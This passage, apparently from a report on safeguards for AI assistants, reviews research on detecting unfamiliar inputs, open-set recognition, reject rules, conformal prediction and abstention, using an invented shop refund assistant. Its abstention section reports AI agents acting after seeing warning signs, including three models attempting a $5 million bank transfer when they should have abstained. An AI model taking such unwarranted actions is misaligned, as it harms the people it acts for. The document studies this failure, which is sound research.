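Li and colleagues also estimated how much better any method could do with a given model's features. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real system wouldn't have. The irreducible error, defined as one minus the oracle's AUROC, was still over 5% for the largest model on ImageNet-OOD. This means that when comparing a familiar image with an unfamiliar one, the oracle ranked more than one pair in 20 the wrong way round. A more complex classifier might extract more from the same features, so 5% isn't a strict limit. The practical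 methods did considerably worse than the oracle.

### The evidence in favor

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. Removing the memos from both datasets and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

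Balachandran describes this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues', because it concerns a flaw that a better test can remove. In the corrected tests, a classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings. No detector without those labels matched it.

Broad pretraining is a stronger counterargument. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that more accurate ones were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. Detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of ImageNet-OOD. Those models had already seen similar objects, so the test no longer measured their response to something new. This help is legitimate for a permitted list, however, because the shop needs to know whether a request is outside its three categories, regardless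 of whether the underlying model has read about closed returns before.

Recent image models can reach much lower error rates than Li and colleagues' averages. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection methods with EVA02-L, the most accurate of its eight ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the result of the best method for each set of images.

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted when 95% of familiar images pass |
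|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older test sets | 12.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic, because nobody running a real system could pick the best method for each kind of unfamiliar input in advance. EVA02-L's training data also included ImageNet-21K, which probably helped it on ImageNet-OOD. Still, stopping more than 80% of unfamiliar inputs is far better than stopping a third.

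Detectors have also had good results on text. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes one for models that summarize documents. Trained without any unfamiliar examples, it had an average AUROC of 0.964 and accepted about 16% of unfamiliar inputs, ranging from 3% to 30% depending on the test set.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, in the last row of the table, is harder because its 655 images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where people had wrongly assigned them to one of the 1,000 classes. The other sets take their unfamiliar images from elsewhere, so a detector may partly be responding to differences in style. One Fi-ImageNet-1k image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators confirm that each image shows something outside the 1,000 classes. The ImageNet classifier that accepted the fewest of these images, a model with 6.7 billion parameters,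 still accepted 64.4% of them.

For a safety system, cases that people have already mistaken for permitted ones are a more relevant test than plants. An attacker will make a request look as ordinary as possible to get past a recognizer, and many honest but unforeseen requests also resemble ordinary ones.

Broad pretraining also helps less in specialized settings. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of industrial images, includes a test in which the familiar items are almonds. Detectors based on CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, usually did worse on this test than specialized detectors.

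A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly as newer training techniques raised accuracy further. No detection method was best for every version, so a developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate would need to test again how well it rejects unfamiliar inputs.

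Developers can also overestimate a detector by testing it on the kind of unfamiliar data they used to tune it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to network features using examples of unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC was 0.945 when the test images came from the same dataset as those examples, but 0.747 when they came from a dataset the detector had never seen. A simple distance-based score that used no unfamiliar examples got 0.808. For ImageNet networks, the fitted detector's AUROC fell less, from 0.989 to 0.917, and stayed above the simple score's 0.891.

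Rozumnyi and colleagues' most encouraging result came from models that compare an image with written labels. Using only the names of the 1,000 known classes, the best of these models accepted 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The researchers then had a language model list objects easily confused with each class, and counted an image as unfamiliar if it matched those names better than the known ones. This lowered the figure to 51.3%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6.0%. The model's features already held most of the necessary information, but using it required a list of what the unfamiliar images might show, which is close to a denylist.

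## Can a recognizer be trained to reject what it has never seen?

A confidence threshold lets a classifier reject inputs even though it has only learned to tell its own classes apart. Open-set recognition includes rejection in the task itself, so a system must both classify known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha et al., 2013) first formally defined the problem.

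### Open space risk

Their example is a classifier that separates photos of dogs from photos of birds and frogs. It is a support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary with the widest possible gap between the two groups. Everything on one side counts as a dog, including a raccoon and any other input far from every dog in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known examples "open space", and they define the risk of accepting inputs there as

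R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the system accepts an input and 0 where it doesn't. O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose a message has a single feature with values from −100 to 100, and every return in the training set falls between 10 and 20. A classifier that accepts all values above 5 covers 95 units, 85 of them outside the range of the examples, so its open space risk is 85/95, or about 0.89. A recognizer that accepts only values from 9 to 21 has a risk of 2/12, or about 0.17.

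Training minimizes R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets how much they count. Without the second term, a system could do well by accepting almost nothing. The training data can include examples from other known classes that the system should reject. These examples, now called known unknowns, have been part of the definition from the start.

The formula penalizes a recognizer for accepting regions far from any training example. It gives all of that space equal weight, because nobody knows how common the unknown classes are or where they lie. But an unknown input that falls between 10 and 20 adds nothing to the risk.

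*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains why adding a reject option to an ordinary classifier doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A support vector machine's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so a confidence threshold rejects inputs near the boundary but still accepts those far beyond the known examples. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second plane parallel to the boundary, with the known examples between the two. This excludes inputs beyond the second plane, but the region between the planes still extends sideways without limit.

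### How OpenMax works

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks with a method called OpenMax. It works on a finished network and replaces the softmax step:

1. Run the training examples through the network and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each, record the scores for all classes before softmax, which together form the activation vector.
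2. Average these vectors within each class to get the class's mean activation.
3. Measure how far each example lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve used for modeling extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main test). The curve turns any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier for that class.
4. For a new input, take the highest-scoring classes (ten worked best) and reduce their scores according to their outlier probabilities, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes.
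5. Add up everything removed and give it as a score to an extra class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The method uses all the scores because scores for related classes tend to rise together. A photo of a hammerhead also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. An image built to fool the network usually raises one score without the related ones, so its activation vector lies far from the class mean.

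Suppose the shop's classifier has only two classes, returns and cancellations. Returns have a mean activation of 9 for "return" and 4 for "cancel". The fitted curve gives an outlier probability of 0.01 at a distance of 1 from that mean, and 0.90 at a distance of 5. To keep the arithmetic short, this example reduces only the top score, by the full outlier probability.

| Message | Scores (return, cancel) | Distance from mean | New scores (return, cancel, unknown) | Softmax result | OpenMax result |
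|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to send my kettle back" | 9, 5 | 1 | 8.91, 5, 0.09 | Return, 98.2% | Return, 98.0% |
| "Do you offer gift wrapping?" | 5, 1 | 5 | 0.5, 1, 4.5 | Return, 98.2% | Unknown, 95.4% |
| "Change the reason on my closed return" | 9, 3 | 1 | 8.91, 3, 0.09 | Return, 99.8% | Return, 99.7% |

Softmax again ignores the overall level of the scores. OpenMax uses that level, so it rejects the question about gift wrapping, but it accepts the edit to a closed return, whose scores are close to those of an ordinary return.

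Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 15,000 from classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or about 4.3% of the test set. Compared with the same network without rejection, the gain was 12.3%. OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, which made up half of the unknowns. The researchers chose its settings using a sample of images from outside the known classes, so even this method needed some examples of unknown images.

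They also report that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a close variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark. The third message in the table is a similar case.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk. As an input moves away from a class mean, its outlier probability can only rise, so the accepted region is bounded. OpenMax should also reject most of the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, because one class's lead in score grows without limit on those inputs, which moves the scores far from every class mean.

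But the proof measures distance in the network's feature space, here the space of activation vectors. An unknown input can still fall near a class mean in that space, as the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment fell among the cats. The theorem limits the size of the accepted region, but not how many unknown inputs fall inside it.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report in *GHOST* that OpenMax was less effective than some simple baselines in later large-scale evaluations. They add that one mislabeled training example can dominate the Weibull fit, because the fit uses only the most extreme distances. Boult is an author of both papers.

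Their replacement, GHOST, records the mean and standard deviation of every feature within each class. For a new input, it measures how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean in the predicted class, adds these distances up, and divides the top logit by the total to get a score. One of the networks has 1,280 features. If an input's features are on average 0.8 standard deviations from their means, the total is 1,024. If they are 1.6 away, the total is 2,048, and the same logit gives half the score.

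GHOST uses only known classes and has no settings to tune. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it accepted 26% to 65% of unknown images in tests with two strong ImageNet networks and four sets of unknowns. Maximum softmax probability accepted 49% to 76%, and GHOST did better for every pairing of network and image set.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also checked whether strict thresholds affect all known classes equally. They set each method to accept 10% of the unknown images in NINCO, then divided the standard deviation of accuracy across classes by its mean. The result was 0.21 for GHOST and 0.45 for maximum softmax probability, so accuracy was more even across classes with GHOST. A shop that looked only at average accuracy might not notice that its assistant was refusing far more exchanges than returns.

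### Accuracy and rejection

A recognizer may not need a special method to reject what it has never seen. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a strong correlation, across network designs and training objectives, between a model's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones. A well-trained ordinary classifier, with its largest logit as the confidence score, could match or beat the specialized methods of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the correlation surprising, since a stronger classifier might be expected to fit the known classes too closely and reject unknown ones less well.

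Even if more accurate models tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes, the best ones can still have high error rates. Vaze and colleagues built a benchmark that divides unknown classes into easy and hard sets by their similarity to the known ones. With Rabinowitz and colleagues' two networks, a test based on the largest logit accepted 63% to 64% of the easy unknowns and 74% of the hard ones. GHOST reduced this to 58% to 60% of the easy unknowns and 62% to 65% of the hard ones. Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 versions also suggests that greater accuracy eventually stops helping.

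### What can be learned in principle

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when any algorithm could succeed at OOD detection. It uses the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably get close to the lowest achievable error. Fang derives a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, then uses it to prove that no algorithm can succeed in several scenarios. The assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and for some practical scenarios Fang gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning.

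Whether a recognizer can learn to reject what it has never seen depends on what we assume about the unforeseen requests. Suppose two shops have the same permitted requests and train their recognizers only on those. In the first shop, many unforeseen requests use exactly the same words as some permitted ones, so the best policy may be to reject that wording. In the second, no unforeseen request uses that wording, so the best policy is to accept it. The training data are the same, so an algorithm can't learn from them which policy is right.

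If there are finitely many possible requests, and no unforeseen request is identical to a permitted one, a recognizer can learn to reject unforeseen requests given enough data. It does so by acting as an exact allowlist, memorizing nearly every permitted request it will receive and rejecting everything else.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard of uniform learnability, which requires one number of training examples to be enough for every case the theory covers. If the number may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how many examples are enough.

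### The dispute over known unknowns

A practical remedy is to train the recognizer on some examples of what it should reject, called known unknowns. These usually go into an extra class, often called a background class, in the hope that they represent everything else it should reject well enough.

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult tested this with a network that recognized handwritten digits. They used Latin letters as the known unknowns and showed the network characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the Devanagari characters fell into the extra class, but many still overlapped with digits. Dhamija and colleagues objected that an extra class forces all unknowns into one region of the feature space, even those that resemble a known class.

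They proposed two alternatives that don't use an extra class. The first trains the network to give every known class the same probability when the input is a known unknown. For such an input, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log p over the known classes. With three classes at one third each, the loss is 1.10. With the probabilities from the kettle example (0.980, 0.018 and 0.002), it is about 3.4. Outlier exposure, a widely used method, works in essentially the same way. The second alternative, Objectosphere, also shrinks the feature vectors of known unknowns toward zero length and keeps those of known classes above a minimum length. Both alternatives did better than earlier methods on small image sets.

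Li and colleagues are skeptical of all these designs. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class, and tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They consider an extra class the most natural fix, but think it works only when the training examples resemble the unknowns that come later. They call this condition unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where each surprise is different.

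They also found that outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most of their tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. For a shop, the comparable problem would be an assistant that becomes unsure about ordinary return requests with typos.

In the most systematic comparison so far, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (November 2026), Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues trained networks from scratch with each design and combined them with different scoring methods. Their small test had four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of known unknowns. Their large tests used ImageNet at three levels of difficulty.

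The table shows results from the small test and the hardest ImageNet test. The measure combines correct classification of known images with rejection of unknown ones, averaged over thresholds. Higher scores are better. PostMax is a scoring method that divides the logits by the length of the feature vector.

| Training method | Small test, softmax score | Hard ImageNet test, softmax score | Hard ImageNet test, PostMax score |
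|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 90.4 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Extra class for known unknowns | 96.3 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.2 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 78.1 | 76.9 |

On the small test, any use of known unknowns helped a lot. On the hard ImageNet test, outlier exposure did worse than the baseline with either score, and PostMax worsened the results of both outlier exposure and Objectosphere. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that the extra class helps at every scale. This is true with a suitable scoring method, but with plain softmax the extra class did slightly worse than the baseline on the hard test.

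### Why two of the methods break down

Van den Bergh and colleagues call the cause "magnitude collapse." Outlier exposure and Objectosphere train the network to produce short feature vectors for known unknowns. If a known unknown looks much like a permitted class, the network shortens that class's vectors too. The class then becomes hard to tell apart from other inputs with vectors near zero, and no later scoring step can recover the lost information.

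They reproduced the effect with handwriting. The digits were the known classes, and the letters a to m were the known unknowns, including "i" and "l", which look like a 1. At the chosen threshold, the network trained only on digits accepted and correctly labeled 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the scoring method. Training on the letters as well lowered this to 58% to 89% with Objectosphere, 66% to 87% with outlier exposure, and 67% to 95% with the extra class.

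An extra class usually avoids the collapse because the network must assign known unknowns to it with high probability. With 101 classes, a gap of 9.2 between the top two logits is enough for 99% probability. Each logit is the length of the feature vector multiplied by a number that depends on the vector's direction, so longer vectors make this gap easier to reach. Training therefore tends to keep the vectors long for all classes, known or not.

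### How far the results conflict

Outlier exposure can do damage, according to both papers. Their results on the extra class are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. In the ImageNet tests, the known classes, the known unknowns and the later unknowns all become more similar to one another as difficulty increases. The known unknowns in the hard test therefore resemble the later unknowns, a condition Li and colleagues consider necessary. In the small test, the researchers drew both groups of unknowns at random from CIFAR-100.

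Van den Bergh and colleagues say that known unknowns can help regardless of how a developer selects them. None of their tests pairs difficult unknowns with known unknowns of a quite different kind, so their results don't support a claim that broad. Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 detectors did much worse on a new dataset, which is also evidence against it.

The advantage of adding an extra class also shrinks when systems are compared at a single threshold. Van den Bergh and colleagues chose a threshold using validation data and measured the share of all test images that each system handled correctly. With PostMax on the hard test, training with the extra class scored 79.4% and training on known classes alone scored 79.1%. On the middle test, the best result with an extra class was 79.7%, below the 80.0% that GHOST reached without known unknowns. With plain softmax on the hard test, adding the class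 lowered the score from 78.2% to 70.7%.

A safety system would probably need a stricter threshold than these. When the researchers allowed only 1% of unknown images through on the hard test, no combination in the main comparison correctly accepted more than 27% of the known ones. When they allowed 10% through, the best combination, the extra class with PostMax, correctly accepted 69% of the known images, compared with 65% for the softmax baseline. At similar error rates, a shop that wanted its recognizer to stop 99 of 100 unforeseen requests might have to send most of its ordinary requests to staff.

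### Permitted lists written in words

Vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions, seem to avoid the need to train on a fixed set of classes. A developer can describe the permitted cases and use the model to check whether an image matches. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces OODConceptBench, which tests how well 37 such models recognize 560 unusual concepts.

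The benchmark sets a threshold for each model at which about 5% of ordinary background images match at least one concept. It then measures how often images match their own concept, so it mostly measures false refusals at a strict threshold. The best model recognized 79.8% of the images in the full set and 59.6% in a harder subset, while the worst recognized 1.3% and 0.5%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Average recognition on the harder subset was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025.

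The results for the harder subset may be too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues built it from images that an older model rated as poor matches for their concepts. Many of the images came from web searches, and the manual check removed only unusable files, so this selection could also have favored mislabeled images.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on the dispute over known unknowns. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's features to separate the benchmark's images from ordinary ones. Accuracy on the full set was 62.7% with one labeled example of each kind and 88.7% with 30 of each, where guessing would give 50%.

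### Learning from both sides

The best recognizers of permitted cases therefore tend to learn from examples of what isn't permitted, just as Anthropic's harm detector improved when its training data included permitted topics. For a shop, the obvious source of such examples is the requests that staff handled because the assistant couldn't. Someone has to collect these and keep them current, which is much the same work as maintaining a denylist.

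Unlike a denylist, a recognizer may still reject a request that nobody anticipated. But in the OpenMax example, it would have allowed the edit to a closed return, because that request was as close to the mean for returns as the message about the kettle was.

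## When should a system abstain, and which design then does less harm?

Whether a system should take an action depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage a mistake would do, and what is lost by holding back. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs E, abstaining costs A, and a correct action costs nothing. If the chance of error is p, acting costs pE on average. The system should therefore act only if

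pE < A, or equivalently p < A/E.

Here are some invented costs for the shop:

| Cost of a mistake | Cost of abstaining | Act only if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| $60, for a wrong refund | $3, for staff time | 5% |
| $3,000, for a wrong bulk refund | $3, for staff time | 0.1% |
| $60, for a wrong refund | $30, for a customer who won't wait until Monday | 50% |

The same model may therefore need different thresholds for different requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the penalty for abstaining vary with the input. In some settings abstaining can be worse than making a mistake, and the rule then favors acting however likely a mistake is.

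The system only needs to know which side of a threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, so the system should act when it is more than 80% sure, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

An error in the estimate matters if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, as it did when the softmax classifier mistook the edit to a closed return for an ordinary return. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

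### Mistakes with different costs

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, describe the three errors a recognizer can make: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known one under the wrong label. They estimate the probability of each error that a given decision could involve. If all three errors are equally serious, these probabilities add up to the chance that the decision is wrong, which is the p in Chow's rule.

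Erlygin and colleagues used this sum to rank decisions by how doubtful they were, as a shop might to choose which ones staff should check first. A ranking scored 1 if it put all the real mistakes first, 0 if it did no better than a random order, and below 0 if it did worse. On a face-recognition test, the equal-cost sum scored 0.44, and a version with weights tuned on separate data scored 0.83. On a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, the equal-cost sum scored −0.15 and the tuned version 0.66.

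The tuned weights did badly at spotting cases in which the system wrongly accepted an unknown topic. Nearly all the mistakes on Yahoo Answers were rejections of known topics, so these rare cases had little effect on the tuning. The AUROC for spotting them fell from 0.77 with equal weights to 0.20, far worse than guessing. Staff who checked the most doubtful decisions first would tend to reach the wrongly accepted requests last. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to how much each kind of error matters in the particular deployment. For a safety system, that means weighting false permits by the damage they do, even if they are too rare to affect an overall score.

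### Guarantees about the cases a system accepts

Often nobody can put a price on mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding what it costs when an autopilot disengages. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes another approach, which is to set a limit on selective risk and then maximize coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the system accepts:

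selective risk = wrong actions / all actions taken

In the first section's example, the refund assistant acted on 860 of 1,000 requests, and 5 of those 860 were harmful. If those were its only mistakes, its selective risk was about 0.6% at 86% coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how often a system can act if it must never be wrong. Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and acts only when those rules all give the same answer. If the true rule is among the candidates, that answer must be correct.

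Suppose the shop approves refunds up to a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,000, and the assistant has to learn the limit from past decisions. Staff approved a refund of $40 and denied one of $60, so the limit could be anything from $40 to $59. The assistant can safely approve refunds up to $40 and deny those of $60 or more. It leaves the amounts in between to staff.

With n candidate rules and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

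1 − (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For 1,000 candidates, 20,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the system accepts at least 96.5% of cases. With only 1,000 examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to 30%.

That guarantee does not hold in general when the number of candidate rules is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the system must reject every input, however many examples it has, even though the rules only divide inputs with a straight line. Neural networks can represent far more rules than straight lines can, so the rules that fit a given set of examples would probably disagree about almost every new input.

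The guarantee of zero errors also requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If the shop never approves refunds on closed returns, none of the 1,000 candidate dollar limits describes its policy. The assistant would wrongly approve a $20 refund on a closed return, because every remaining rule allows $20.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method tolerates some errors and works with an ordinary trained network:

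1. Sort a set of labeled examples by the network's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the mistakes among the examples above it.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count.
4. Raise the threshold if this figure is above the target, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat.

If a system makes no mistakes on n accepted examples, the upper limit b on its error rate, with confidence 1 − δ, comes from (1 − b)^n = δ. With 300 examples and δ = 0.05, b is about 1%. Showing that fewer than one action in 10,000 goes wrong would take about 30,000 examples without a mistake. The full method needs somewhat more because it tries several thresholds.

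Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on the small photos of CIFAR-10, with a 99.9% chance that each guarantee would hold:

| Target error rate | Error rate on test photos | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 6.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

Cutting the error rate to about a seventh of its original value required abstaining on a fifth of the photos. A network can also learn when to abstain while it learns to classify. Hasan and colleagues describe SelectiveNet, whose developers set a target coverage, the share of inputs the network should accept, and penalize the network during training if it accepts less.

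### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the 1990s, produces a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the guarantee as

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the developer is willing to accept. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a common procedure that works with any model. For the shop it could go like this, with invented numbers:

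1. Take 99 past messages whose correct labels are known. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. For a 90% guarantee, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new message, include every label whose score would be at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

The assistant then acts only if the set contains exactly one label.

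| Message | Probabilities | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to send my kettle back" | Return 0.98 | Return | Acts, correctly |
| "Send it back or swap it, whichever is quicker" | Return 0.50, exchange 0.45 | Return, exchange | Asks staff |
| "Change the reason on my closed return" | Return 0.98 | Return | Acts, wrongly |

The method handles the ambiguous message well but can't help with the closed return, because the classifier has no correct label to put in the set.

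Even for familiar messages, more than 10% of the assistant's actions can be wrong under a 90% guarantee. Suppose 50 of 100 messages get two labels, one of which is always correct, and the assistant acts only on the other 50. All ten misses could then fall among those 50, giving an error rate of 20%. A guarantee for each individual input would be stronger, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to provide one is to include every label every time, in which case the assistant would never act.

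A shop could also use conformal methods to set a recognizer's threshold so that it accepts at least 95% of permitted requests. This limits false refusals of familiar requests, but not the number of unforeseen requests the recognizer accepts.

### When requests come from a new source

Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that the examples used to set the threshold and the later inputs come independently from the same source. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains as meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. If a shop calibrates its assistant on 99 messages about returns and then starts renting out kettles, the first message about a rental can only come last, so the orderings are not equally probable and the guarantee no longer applies.

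Suppose the assistant acts on 8,000 requests and makes 80 mistakes, which just meets a 1% limit. Then 1,000 rental requests arrive, none of which fits its labels. If it acts on 600 of them, all wrongly, it has made 680 mistakes in 8,600 actions, or 7.9%. The original 1% rate was correct, but for a different mix of requests.

Some conformal methods allow for changes in the mix of inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) covers versions for covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the correct answer for each stays the same. These methods give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, which they can't do for rentals if the shop has no examples of them.

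El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error rule is more robust in that every accepted answer is still correct wherever the input comes from, as long as the true rule is among the candidates and hasn't changed. But the coverage guarantee fails, so the system may accept very little.

### Abstention in language models

Developers of assistants built on language models often rely on the model to decide when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered outright. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight.

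Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from nearly all of these questions to almost none. Larger models were barely better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it made answers to ordinary questions more accurate. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Instructions describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

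Those models are now old, and answering a question is different from taking an action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 newer models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

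| Model | Tasks completed when it should act | Abstained when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The agents were no more likely to abstain when a task would change something than when it only involved getting information. When problems came up partway through a task, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer when they should have abstained, and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

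Models that plan actions for robots also often fail to abstain. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of instructions that could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT 5.4 family less likely to abstain.

Developers could try giving a model Chow's rule directly. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling it that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer scores p on average, where p is now the chance that it is right, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models and found that offering the option to abstain had a large effect, while the threshold had almost none. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with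 either an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

The models Moon tested barely used the threshold, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better, since four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' own test abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering.

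Moon also applied the threshold t in code, using the model's estimated probability that its answer was correct, so raising t could never increase the number of answers. When Moon calibrated these probabilities on the test questions themselves, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5. When he calibrated them on one collection of trivia questions and used them on another, it did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75. Code can enforce a threshold reliably, but the probabilities still need to be calibrated for the questions the system receives.

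### Comparing the designs

In an invented example, a shop's assistant receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 9,000 are harmless and of permitted kinds, 100 are harmful in ways the shop has already identified, and 900 are unforeseen. Of the unforeseen requests, 90 are harmful and 810 are harmless.

The shop is choosing between three systems. The harm detector misses 5% of known harmful requests and 60% of unforeseen harmful ones, and it blocks 1% of harmless requests. The learned recognizer accepts 95% of requests of permitted kinds, 10% of known harmful requests and 60% of unforeseen requests, whether harmful or not. An exact list also accepts 95% of requests of permitted kinds, but only 1% of known harmful requests and 1% of unforeseen ones.

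| System | False permits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm detector | 5 + 54 = 59 | 1% of 9,810 = 98 |
| Learned recognizer | 10 + 54 = 64 | 450 + 324 = 774 |
| Exact list | 1 + 0.9 = about 2 | 450 + 802 = about 1,250 |

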